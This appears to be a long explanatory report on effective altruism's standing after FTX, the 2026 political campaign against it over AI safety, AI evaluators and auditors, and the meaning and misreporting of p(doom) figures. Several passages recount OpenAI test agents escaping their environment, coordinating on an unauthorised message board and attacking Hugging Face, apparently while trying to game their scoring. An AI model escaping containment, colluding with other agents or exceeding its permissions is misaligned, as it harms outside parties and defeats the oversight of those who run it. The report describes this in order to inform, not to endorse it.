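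*How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), which collected these results on the movement's forum, concluded that the crash hadn't affected attitudes much. CEA had also asked people who ran university groups how worried they were about their image on campus, and the average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect.

A commenter pointed out that a student who learned about effective altruism from a friend in 2021 and came to distrust it after FTX could answer both questions in the student survey without mentioning the scandal. The survey should have asked directly whether students had concerns about the movement. The survey shows that few students thought of effective altruism mainly as Bankman-Fried's movement, but some may still have thought less of it because of him.

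### What members think

The damage was much greater inside the movement. Rethink Priorities surveyed members in December 2022, a month after the collapse. Among the 951 who rated their satisfaction with the community both before and after FTX, 43% gave a lower score for afterwards, 53% the same score and 4% a higher one. Most of the declines were only one point out of ten. But over 30% of respondents said they had substantially lost trust in the movement's public figures or leadership.

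Members were more forgiving of the community's response; 47% thought it had been good and 21% did not. One complained that leaders had cited legal reasons for going quiet just when people needed to hear from them. Another guessed that within two years FTX would have a negligible effect on satisfaction.

Satisfaction was still falling a year later. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Jamie E and Sleegers, 2024) reported an average of 6.77 out of 10 around the end of 2023, down from 6.99 at the end of 2022. The forum summary had given about 7.5 for the earlier survey, so the exact size of the original fall is uncertain. Both surveys probably understate the damage, because people who left in disgust were less likely to answer.

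Donors reacted less strongly. Fundraisers at organisations linked to Effective Ventures said the biggest change was the loss of FTX's grants. A couple of large donors became more cautious about paying to expand the movement, while a few others gave more to fill the gap.

### Recovery, and a different complaint

By late 2026 the movement was growing again. Giving What We Can kept gaining pledgers in 2025. Zachary Robinson, who runs CEA, told AFP "we're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at its New York conference in October, though the article gave no figure. AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* also described a resurgence, which it linked to new fortunes from AI. New money doesn't show that members trust their leaders again, and there is no later satisfaction score to compare with the one from 2023.

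Effective altruism's reputation seems to have suffered more among elites than among the public, though elite opinion is harder to measure. In 2023 people in the movement heard that FTX had particularly alarmed those who worked in policy, and some friendly organisations didn't want to be publicly associated with the movement. These are anecdotes, but a few hundred officials, editors and donors can affect a movement's prospects even though they are too few to change the result of a national poll.

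The press had also found a new reason to worry by the autumn of 2026. The Economist leader republished by the Hindustan Times called effective altruism "admirable, but dangerous" and praised its members for predicting AI's rapid progress. It didn't mention FTX, and mainly warned that controlling AI would give a small group of people too much power.

FTX was still causing controversy for the movement in November 2026, when *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, reported an uproar over Manifund, a fundraising organisation in the movement, hiring Caroline Ellison. Ellison ran Alameda in its last years and was convicted for her part in the fraud. Jacobin also accused effective altruists of increasingly giving their money to each other.

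No published poll seems to have measured opinion of effective altruism since the US government began attacking it that September. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) claimed that most people who know its principles support it, and contrasted this with President Trump's net approval rating of minus 26%. The 2025 survey makes the claim about support plausible, but the comparison is unfair because almost every American has an opinion of Trump, while only one or two in a hundred could explain what effective altruism is.

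## Why did effective altruism become a political target in 2025 and 2026?

The Trump administration wanted American companies to develop AI quickly and opposed most AI regulation. Effective altruists had paid for much of the research and advocacy in favour of caution, so the president's allies blamed them for the public's fear of AI. One of his advisers made the accusation in November 2025. It grew into a government campaign in September 2026, after the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower development.

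### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

The adviser was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI and crypto czar. In a post on X, he argued that Americans' distrust of AI wasn't genuine and that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to create it. Roytburg (2025), in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, reported that Sacks relied on the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies tech culture. Weiss-Blatt had mapped hundreds of groups that want strict rules for advanced AI or a halt to its development. She traced much of their money to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried and Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In her view, the movement was "top down" rather than grassroots.

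Weiss-Blatt's research supports the claim that a small circle of donors pays for much of the field. Sacks also needed to show that their money had changed public opinion, and his evidence was a poll in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. But the two countries differ in many ways besides how much effective altruists spend in each. A better test would compare Americans with people in other rich countries where the movement spends little, or check whether opinion of AI worsened as the grants grew.

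Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs rather than extinction. If the donors were trying to make the public fear extinction, they mostly failed. He added that a risk doesn't become less serious because some rich people believe in it.

Sacks also called the warnings a strategy of "regulatory capture", in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Vice President JD Vance had suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors. This complaint is more plausible about Anthropic than about the donors' non-profits, because a large company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a new rival can't.

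The administration became more worried about AI in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's Mythos model was so good at finding ways to hack software that officials considered reviewing powerful new models before their release, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Trump had scrapped Biden-era safety testing requirements when he returned to office. At the same time, his administration was trying to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company wouldn't let the Pentagon use its models for every lawful purpose. Singer writes that Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that act without human involvement. This dispute began months before administration officials started talking about effective altruism.

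### From the Hugging Face attack to Amodei's essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the attack on July 21. Two days later, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the incident as his reason. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act the same day.

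On July 28, about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the government to slow down the automation of AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. On August 26, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page investigation of the attack.

The issue reached a much larger audience on September 8, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from Anthropic. He warned on X that AI developers sincerely thought the technology might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself. The post received about 170 million views. Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher, soon resigned from Google DeepMind with a similar warning, and his former colleague Josh Engels said he had left to join METR, according to The Free Press Journal.

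Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. He urged the government and the leading companies to work together to limit the speed of AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk expressed support within hours.

### The administration's response

Trump rejected the idea almost at once. On September 14 he joined a technology conference by phone and told the audience, "The robots will not be taking over." He called the idea "a hoax", and on social media he compared it to claims of Russian election interference. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong president.

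The Defense Department then posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* that Emil Michael, one of the department's under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Singer thinks this was the first public suggestion that effective altruism had influenced Amodei's appeal. But right-wing users of X had also begun tracing the movement's money after Coxon's resignation. By September 17, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) was describing an organised effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

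The following week a memo circulated in the White House. Curi and Caputo, who obtained it, reported that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there. He accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living" and of building an "AI-doom pipeline". He called the Amodeis' family and professional ties "the Anthropic knot". The memo also covered abortion, veganism and rights for digital minds, but didn't directly connect Amodei to any of them.

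Altman, Hassabis and Musk had also asked for a slower pace, so Amodei's request for one doesn't fully explain why he became the main target. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's allies considered him an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Officials had earlier advised against a meeting with the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for him. The movement's membership also made it convenient to attack, and officials could mock it more easily than they could explain why Musk was wrong. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. Most were men, and the group was highly educated.

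The administration also had its own reasons to oppose a slowdown. It feared that China would overtake the United States and that the stock market, which AI companies had lifted, would fall. These concerns are serious, but they don't show that the warnings about AI are false.

Forlini suggested that the attacks had backfired, because public hostility to AI had apparently grown since they began. In a recent Politico poll, 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but a single poll can't show what changed people's minds. An Ipsos survey published in March, before the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the government's campaign, found that 66% of American adults wanted to slow AI development.

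The attacks didn't keep Amodei out of the White House for long. On September 27, *Amodei critics target Trump with hit piece before White House dinner* (Curi, 2026) reported on a briefing that his critics had designed to make him look bad. Two days later, Amodei was at the White House with other technology executives to sign an agreement with Trump.

### Auditors and evaluators

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. They promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording allows a company to hire a commercial auditing firm instead of a non-profit such as METR. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics had already attacked some non-profit evaluators for their ties to effective altruism.

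Auditors mostly check whether a company follows its stated procedures, while evaluators usually give an AI system questions or scenarios to find out what it can do and whether it misbehaves. A company could pass an audit even if its newest model had a dangerous ability that nobody had looked for.

Critics have good reason to worry about the non-profits' funding. Tallinn and Moskovitz fund safety groups, including Redwood, and were early investors in Anthropic, so they may benefit if evaluators are lenient with it. METR's policy of taking no money from AI labs wouldn't rule out pressure from a donor who had invested in one.

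Auditing firms have a more direct conflict of interest, because the companies they inspect usually pay them. Avani Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, wrote about the accord in *The giant loophole in the White House AI deal* (Desai, 2026). Her firm sells AI assessments, so she has an interest in how companies close the loophole.

Handing the checks to an auditing firm with no connection to effective altruism wouldn't make them much more reliable either. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems become more complex.

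Evaluators also depend on the companies for access. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

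The government could do the work itself, but that raises doubts about political independence. In November, sources told the Associated Press that the White House had asked officials at the federal centre for AI standards to report informally to one of the White House's own offices. The centre belongs to the Commerce Department and is supposed to be independent, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Officials who answer to the president may find it hard to publish a warning that he has already called a hoax.

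### A few people deciding for everyone

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, criticized the movement by comparing AI safety to Marxism-Leninism in a post that ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz* (2026) translated into Spanish. He argued that Lenin's followers claimed special knowledge of where history was bound to go, and that people who fear AI claim similar knowledge of where humanity will probably go. In his view, both groups use an elaborate theory to conclude that an enlightened few should restrict everyone else for their own good. In an essay for The Free Press, he also accused effective altruists of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

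The conservative writer known as DataRepublican drew a similar lesson from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who warned against the belief that a clever enough person can calculate the future and organise society accordingly. DataRepublican argues that effective altruists make this mistake when they put a value on the distant future, and that past predictions of overpopulation and mass starvation were also used as excuses for coercion.

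The argument is strong when a few companies and their advisers negotiate limits in private. Nobody elected them, and people who lose the benefits of a delayed technology have no say. Effective altruists are also unusually confident in probabilities they can't measure.

However, experts often claim to know more than the public about a danger, and governments restrict people on their advice, as with building codes. Citizens accept this partly because outsiders can check the engineers' reasoning and elected officials can overrule them. The employees who signed the July letter asked the government to act, and Altman said he would welcome federal safety requirements. If Congress passed such a law, citizens could vote out the people responsible.

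Sankar's objection also applies to the people building AI. If AI might kill large numbers of people, a few thousand engineers and investors are imposing that risk on everyone else without asking. Most people also have no part in the decision to leave the companies alone. Sankar works for a company that sells AI software to the military, so he too has an interest in the outcome.

DataRepublican admits that conservatives sometimes reason as effective altruists do. The post's example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to prepare for them. If the research had a 70% chance of preventing the next swine flu but a 1% chance of releasing a virus that kills 10 million people, the risk would amount to 100,000 expected deaths, and many conservatives would ban it. Conservatives may disagree with effective altruists about AI mainly because they think an AI disaster is less likely.

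### Was there a plan?

The most serious accusation is that effective altruists secretly planned the events of that summer. The Stanford Review described a "premeditated effort" to win support for a government slowdown, and listed personal and financial links between the people involved. Shared funding does not prove joint planning, because two groups can receive money from the same donor without ever speaking to each other. Evidence of a plan would include messages between the groups, shared drafts or an agreed timetable.

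These are some of the links that the newspaper reported:

| Reported link | Type of link | Evidence of joint planning |
|---|---|---|
| Page Hedley of Guidelight AI Standards, which helped with the letter, was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund | Past job | None. The fund collapsed in 2022, and Hedley held the post from 2024 to 2025 |
| Steven Adler, also of Guidelight, donated to a political committee whose money comes mostly from Anthropic, through another group | Political donation | Little. He gave the money in April, three months before the attack |
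| Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund supports both Encode AI, which helped with the letter, and Redwood, which helped to investigate the attack | Shared donor | Weak. Both may want to please him, but nothing shows that he asked for either project |
| Redwood's founder, Buck Shlegeris, once dated Caroline Ellison, who ran Bankman-Fried's trading firm | Past relationship | None |
| The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and Encode's general counsel was among the first to repost it | Timing | Good evidence that Coxon planned his publicity and may have told Encode |

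The details about Longview are accurate, since TIME gave the same figure for its grant in 2023, but they don't support the conclusion. The timing of Coxon's posts is much better evidence. His account was less than a week old and had no followers, yet three other accounts reposted him within 15 minutes, so somebody had almost certainly told them to expect the post. But people who resign in protest often speak to a newspaper first, and planning an announcement a few days ahead doesn't require a larger plot.

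To plan the whole sequence, someone would have had to know in advance that OpenAI's agents would attack Hugging Face. OpenAI ran the agents and, in its technical report, acknowledged what they had done. Obernolte was amending an earlier version of his bill, so he had probably begun work on it before the attack. The letter's organisers may also have started before then, since collecting 1,300 signatures takes time. If so, they planned ahead for reasons unrelated to Hugging Face.

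The newspaper also claimed that more than 1,200 agents had "colluded to escape". METR's *Brief independent investigation* found instead that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board they weren't supposed to have, but only about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test would score them. METR could have chosen a more sinister explanation if it had wanted to frighten the public.

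The letter also doesn't look like a secret operation. The Stanford Review quoted a statement, apparently from the letter's organisers, that it had received "organizational support from two independent nonprofits", so they had named the groups that helped them. And Coxon accused Anthropic of gambling with people's lives while it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which would be a strange thing for Anthropic to arrange.

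DataRepublican argues more from the movement's ideas than from its links. DataRepublican claims that effective altruists may feel they must stop AI "by any means necessary", and that they want to control both AI development and AI safety. The post doesn't explain why so many of them work at the companies building AI. It also treats their conflicts of interest as something they want, but doesn't quote anyone who wants them. A critic who interprets every objection to the movement as something its members want can't find evidence against the theory.

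A weaker version of the accusation is probably true. People who already knew each other and wanted a slowdown saw an opportunity after the attack and helped each other use it. The public should know who they are and who pays them, but their cooperation doesn't make their proposals wrong.

Other writers have looked for similar plots at universities. *The Effective Altruism Trojan Horse at Harvard*, an article in the student publication The Harvard Salient, accused the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) of paying recent graduates to pretend to be students and recruit on campus. Political and religious groups normally recruit on campus too, but pretending to be a student would be deceptive, and that part of the accusation most needs an answer.

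### Lobbying money

AI companies and their investors fund political campaigns on both sides of the debate over AI regulation. Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, a non-profit that can spend money on politics without naming its donors, according to The Stanford Review. Public First provides most of the money for the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Adler supported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, back Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes strict regulation.

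The $1 billion in Weiss-Blatt's research is a total for several donors, and it includes research on how to make AI safe as well as advocacy. Comparing it with what the industry spends on one election would greatly exaggerate the movement's political power. The right comparison for Leading the Future is Public First, which gets most of its money from a company, not from effective altruist donors.

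The administration can also pressure legislators without spending money. Trump officials urged Republicans in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, according to Platformer.

The movement's critics may have more to fear from future donations. When Anthropic went public at a value of $1.5 trillion, its seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares was worth $112 billion, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is more than 100 times the total in Weiss-Blatt's research. But the founders haven't promised the money to effective altruist causes, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one of them would donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children.

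### How effective altruists replied

Peter Singer at first took the Defense Department's post for satire. In his column, he asked how a government that had created a Department of Government Efficiency could object to effectiveness. He complained that the White House memo repeated his most controversial views on other subjects without explaining them or showing that they had influenced the movement. He was most worried that Trump would turn AI safety into a partisan issue, as he had done with climate change, and make international cooperation impossible.

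Later, Singer told AP that it was "a complete mischaracterization" to say effective altruism is all about slowing down AI. He said AI safety was only one part of the movement and, in his view, not the largest. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, made a similar point to AFP in November. He also thought the movement's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them", and saw the attention as a chance to explain them better.

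They are right that the movement does much more than work on AI. But this doesn't answer Sacks or Sankar, who object to what effective altruists do about AI. Singer's description is also becoming less accurate, since AI had become members' most common top priority by 2024. A better reply would explain which AI policies the movement's donors support and how people outside it can influence them.

### Criticism from the left

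Some of the movement's critics dislike Trump just as much. The New Republic described the dispute as a feud between effective altruists and the "techno-fascist right", but added that the two groups overlap. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk have funded parts of the movement. In the magazine's view, effective altruism appeals to billionaires because it gives them a moral excuse for being rich. If a fortune can save thousands of lives, its owner has a reason to make it larger and keep control of it.

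Amy Schiller, a fundraiser and academic, told AP that earning to give can support the economic relationships that cause the problems charities try to solve. She also thinks the movement undervalues things that are hard to measure, such as a children's theatre group that transforms life in a small rural community.

These critics share Sankar's suspicion of a self-appointed elite, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. Sankar wants effective altruists to stop restricting AI companies. The New Republic objects to the power of technology billionaires in general, including those who side with Trump, and leaving AI companies alone would make those billionaires more powerful.

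## What does a p(doom) figure mean, and how is it reported?

Researchers use "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom", to mean one person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The number that drew the most attention in the argument over AI in September 2026 came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He wrote on X that he thought there was a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. People use the term for different catastrophes over different periods, so comparing two people's figures doesn't necessarily show whether they agree.

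### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "p(doom)" is in a comment that the programmer Tim Tyler left on LessWrong in May 2009. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom). He suspected that some of them wanted attention, because "doom sells". His examples were the astronomer Martin Rees and the politician Al Gore, so he seems to have meant doom from any cause, not just AI.

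According to L'Express, a French-language newspaper in Canada, Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised the term. Mostly rationalists and AI researchers used it until 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, began to warn about AI. That December the New York Times called p(doom) a "morbid new statistic". In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objects that it isn't a statistic, because nobody has measured anything.

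Most people first heard such figures in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Hubinger publicly backed his warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described an online panic as millions discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss the odds of human extinction. Hinton and Elon Musk had been giving estimates similar to Hubinger's for years.

### Credence and frequency

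Some probabilities come from counting. More than a million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die in road crashes each year, so the average person's chance of dying in one is roughly 0.01% a year. Others follow from the rules of a game, such as the odds of winning a prize in Britain's National Lottery (about 1 in 4.9). HuffPost Greece contrasted both with p(doom). The chance of a pandemic is harder to estimate. Researchers use past outbreaks and models to put the chance of one as severe as Covid-19 at 2% to 3% a year.

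A p(doom) is a credence, a probability that expresses how strongly one person believes something. It can't be calculated from past frequency, because AI has never wiped out humanity. Someone with a credence of 10% thinks the catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Two people can know the same facts and have different credences without either making an arithmetical mistake.

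Frequencies can still inform a credence. A commenter on *ai might kill everyone*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, started from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction in any ten years. The commenter then lowered this to 1 in 10 million, a guess based on their judgement that humans are much hardier than other mammals. The calculation assumes that the next ten years will be like the past, which people who fear AI deny.

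Hinton admits that his own numbers aren't measurements. He told CNN in August 2026 that people who estimate such probabilities are "just giving you their gut feeling" (Scribner, 2026, *Here's how AI could kill us all*). He gives numbers anyway to show that the risk is serious. Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'* quotes him comparing the risk to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board.

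Axios pointed out that people inside and outside AI labs often hear a p(doom) figure differently. Insiders can use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, while to outsiders it sounds like an aircraft maker's head of safety warning passengers before take-off. Insiders can forget that a sincere 10% is an alarming thing to believe, and outsiders may assume that the figure is based on tests and recorded failures.

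### What a figure needs

To interpret a p(doom) figure, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, what period it covers, whether it assumes that someone builds advanced AI, and whether it assumes that people try to prevent a catastrophe.

A p(doom) figure depends heavily on what counts as doom. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. In April 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave a roughly 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that AI would take over. A journalist could fairly have reported either number as his p(doom).

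News outlets have reported Hinton's range of 10% to 20% as the chance of different outcomes. Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him giving it as the chance that AI systems "will take over". Axios gives it as the chance of human extinction, and NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* as the chance of "catastrophic harm". Extinction is only one kind of catastrophic harm, so it must be less likely than catastrophic harm in general, unless every such catastrophe would kill everyone.

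Many p(doom) figures have no end date, though Hinton's sometimes do. He put the chance of catastrophic harm at 20% within 20 years at a conference session summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In September 2026 he told the BBC that he used to think the danger might arrive in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now in perhaps 10 or less, as Infobae's *Quizá en 10 años o menos* (2026) reported. Someone who keeps the same percentage but shortens the period has raised their estimate of the risk per year.

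Some figures apply only if somebody builds a particular kind of AI. Geoffrey Irving, a former researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave a figure of 50% in October 2026, conditional on the creation of artificial superintelligence. Bengio's estimate of about 20%, by contrast, already allows for a 50% chance that AI doesn't reach human-level abilities within a decade.

A speaker's assumptions about prevention are the hardest to find out. The pseudonymous founder of 15.ai, an AI voice website, stated theirs unusually clearly in September 2026. They put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% because they expected that "humanity will always find ways to intervene". Christiano assumed the opposite that month, without giving a number. He expected people to lose control of superintelligence permanently "if we build" it "without more robust alignment", and added that most people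 could then die. Both could be right, because Christiano was describing what would happen if intervention failed or never came.

Very low figures are just as ambiguous. Suppose somebody thinks there is a one in a million chance that an AI with the wrong goals will kill everyone by 2032. They might doubt that anyone will build a capable enough AI by then, doubt that such an AI could take over, or even expect it to take over but leave people alive. A safety campaigner would respond very differently to each of these views.

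### Converting one figure into another

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody will build advanced AI by a certain date, and a 20% chance that it will cause a catastrophe by then if they do. The overall chance is the product of the two:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, or 10%

This leaves out catastrophes from weaker AI. The researcher could honestly answer a question about p(doom) with either 10%, the overall risk, or 20%, the risk if advanced AI arrives by that date. If later progress convinced them that advanced AI was certain to arrive by then, their overall figure would double to 20%, although they would think the technology no more dangerous than before.

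The same beliefs can also produce different figures depending on what people assume about prevention. The researcher might think that, once advanced AI exists, the risk is 35% if companies carry on as they do now and 5% if governments impose strict safety rules. If they consider the two cases equally likely, the average is their 20%. A campaigner for the rules would probably quote the 35%, and a government that had just passed them would prefer the 5%.

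Converting between periods takes a little more care. If the risk is 10% in every decade, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% for one decade and 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for two. Three conversions follow from this:

| Period | Calculation | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 1 − 0.9^(1/10) | about 1% |
| Twenty years | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |
| Autumn 2026 to the end of 2100, or 7.4 decades | 1 − 0.9^7.4 | about 54% |

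Adding 10 points per decade would give 74% by 2100 and eventually more than 100%, which is impossible. Converted to a rate per decade, 20% in 20 years and 10% in ten years are almost the same, even though the first sounds twice as bad. A figure of 10% by 2100 is only about 1.4% per decade. The press may report a p(doom) of 10% both for someone who gives 10% by 2100 and for someone who gives 10% by 2036, although the second person thinks the risk per decade is about seven times as high.

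These conversions assume a constant risk, which few people expect. A commenter on *the basic argument for ai safety*, another forum post, thinks that superintelligence is far more likely to arrive in a decade that already has surprising progress and worried experts than centuries later. Anybody who agrees could put most of the danger in the next ten or twenty years, so their figure for 2100 might be only slightly higher than their figure for 2036. A reader therefore can't calculate one figure from the other.

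### How the press retold Hubinger's estimate

Hubinger's estimate was more precise than most. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes both researchers' posts at length. After agreeing with Coxon that AI might wipe out humanity, Hubinger put the probability at ">10% within the next decade".

He therefore specified the event, human extinction, and a period that ends around September 2036. He didn't make the figure conditional on anyone building superintelligence, so it is presumably his overall estimate. He wrote that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, but didn't say whether his figure allowed for finding one in time. The ">" sets only a minimum, so someone who thinks the chance is 11% and someone who thinks it is 60% could both have written that sentence.

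In his warning, Coxon had given an earlier deadline, "the end of the decade" (around 2030), but no percentage. Several journalists mixed the two statements together.

Shendruk quoted Hubinger correctly, then restated his estimate as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us "by 2030". The date probably came from Coxon. IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* had already used 2030 in its headline, as a fair paraphrase of Coxon's words. The blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, made the same mistake as Shendruk, describing Hubinger's estimate as "over 10% this decade". Adding a deadline changes the meaning a lot. At a constant rate, a 10% risk by the end of 2030 would grow to about 22% by September 2036, which Hubinger might believe but didn't write.

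L'Express wrongly attributed the estimate to Coxon and left out the "more than", reporting a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. A Chinese report of a BBC interview with Hinton, 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), also attributed the estimate to Coxon but kept the "more than".

TRT Haber's Turkish report, *Yapay zekanın "tüm insanları öldürebilme" ihtimali yüzde 10'dan fazla*, gave Hubinger's figure accurately but shifted Coxon's date in the other direction, translating "end of the decade" as ten years. This is partly because "decade" in English can mean either the 2020s or any ten years. Briefly's *Shut It Down* gave the correct number but wrongly described Hubinger as a former employee. Readers may well judge a warning differently if its author still works for the company.

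Hubinger also called the risk from present models "low" and said he was worried about a superintelligence that might arise when AI improves itself. Coxon told CNN, "Right now there's no risk of extinction." GDN Online included Hubinger's caveat and noted that he hadn't explained how AI might wipe out humanity. A reader who saw only the percentage could easily have thought it referred to existing chatbots.

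The estimate changed again on September 9, when the BBC asked Hinton whether there was a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* wrote that he had called the prediction of more than 10% not unreasonable, which is slightly stronger than what he said. He also told the BBC that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate, but that it would be very foolish to put the risk at 1%. These two remarks seem to conflict, because rejecting 1% requires some basis for estimating the risk, unless he meant only that nobody should be confident that the risk is small.

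### What well-known people have said

These statements cover most of the range. Some are recent, while others are old or undated but still circulate as current:

| Person | Figure | Date | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next decade | Post on X, in Hindustan Times |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | A decade | BBC interview, in NDTV Profit |
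| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% to 20% | September 2026 | Catastrophic harm | Not given | Interview, in NDTV Profit |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | September 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not given | Interview, in Axios |
| Yoshua Bengio | About 20% | July 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | Unclear | Interview with ABC News in Australia |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | More than 95% | Not given | Human extinction | Not given | List in Shendruk |
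| Yann LeCun, AMI Labs | "A lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | Reported September 2026 | "Doom" | Not given | Post on X, in Scribner |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | 0% | Reported September 2026 | AI destroys the world | By 2030 | NDTV Profit |

Only three of the eight entries have both a clear event and a clear period. Amodei could easily be less worried about extinction than Hubinger, even though Amodei's figure is 25% and Hubinger's minimum is 10%, because Amodei's figure is for things going really badly, which could happen in many ways without killing everyone. Bengio's figure is more than three years old and predates most of the progress that alarmed people in 2026.

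Yudkowsky's figure may be conditional on somebody building a superhuman AI. The title of the book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a claim about what happens in that case. A reader could accept that claim and still have a low p(doom) if they expected governments to ban the technology worldwide.

Huang's and Hinton's published figures conflict less than they seem to. Huang's zero is only for the destruction of the world by 2030, while Hinton's 10% to 20% covers lesser catastrophes and has no deadline. The two still disagree. At a constant rate, a 10% chance of extinction within a decade would mean about a 4% chance by the end of 2030, which is higher than Huang's zero.

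Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) quotes Huang's objection to Hinton's figure: "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Huang is right that the figure isn't a scientific measurement, but neither is his own 0%, which expresses much more confidence. Hinton points out that Huang sells the chips AI companies need.

### What the lists leave out

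Websites and newspapers often publish p(doom) figures as a list of names with a percentage beside each. Shendruk's list covers five people and gives no events, conditions or dates for their percentages. It puts OpenAI's Sam Altman at "more than 0%", which is consistent with almost any opinion about the risk.

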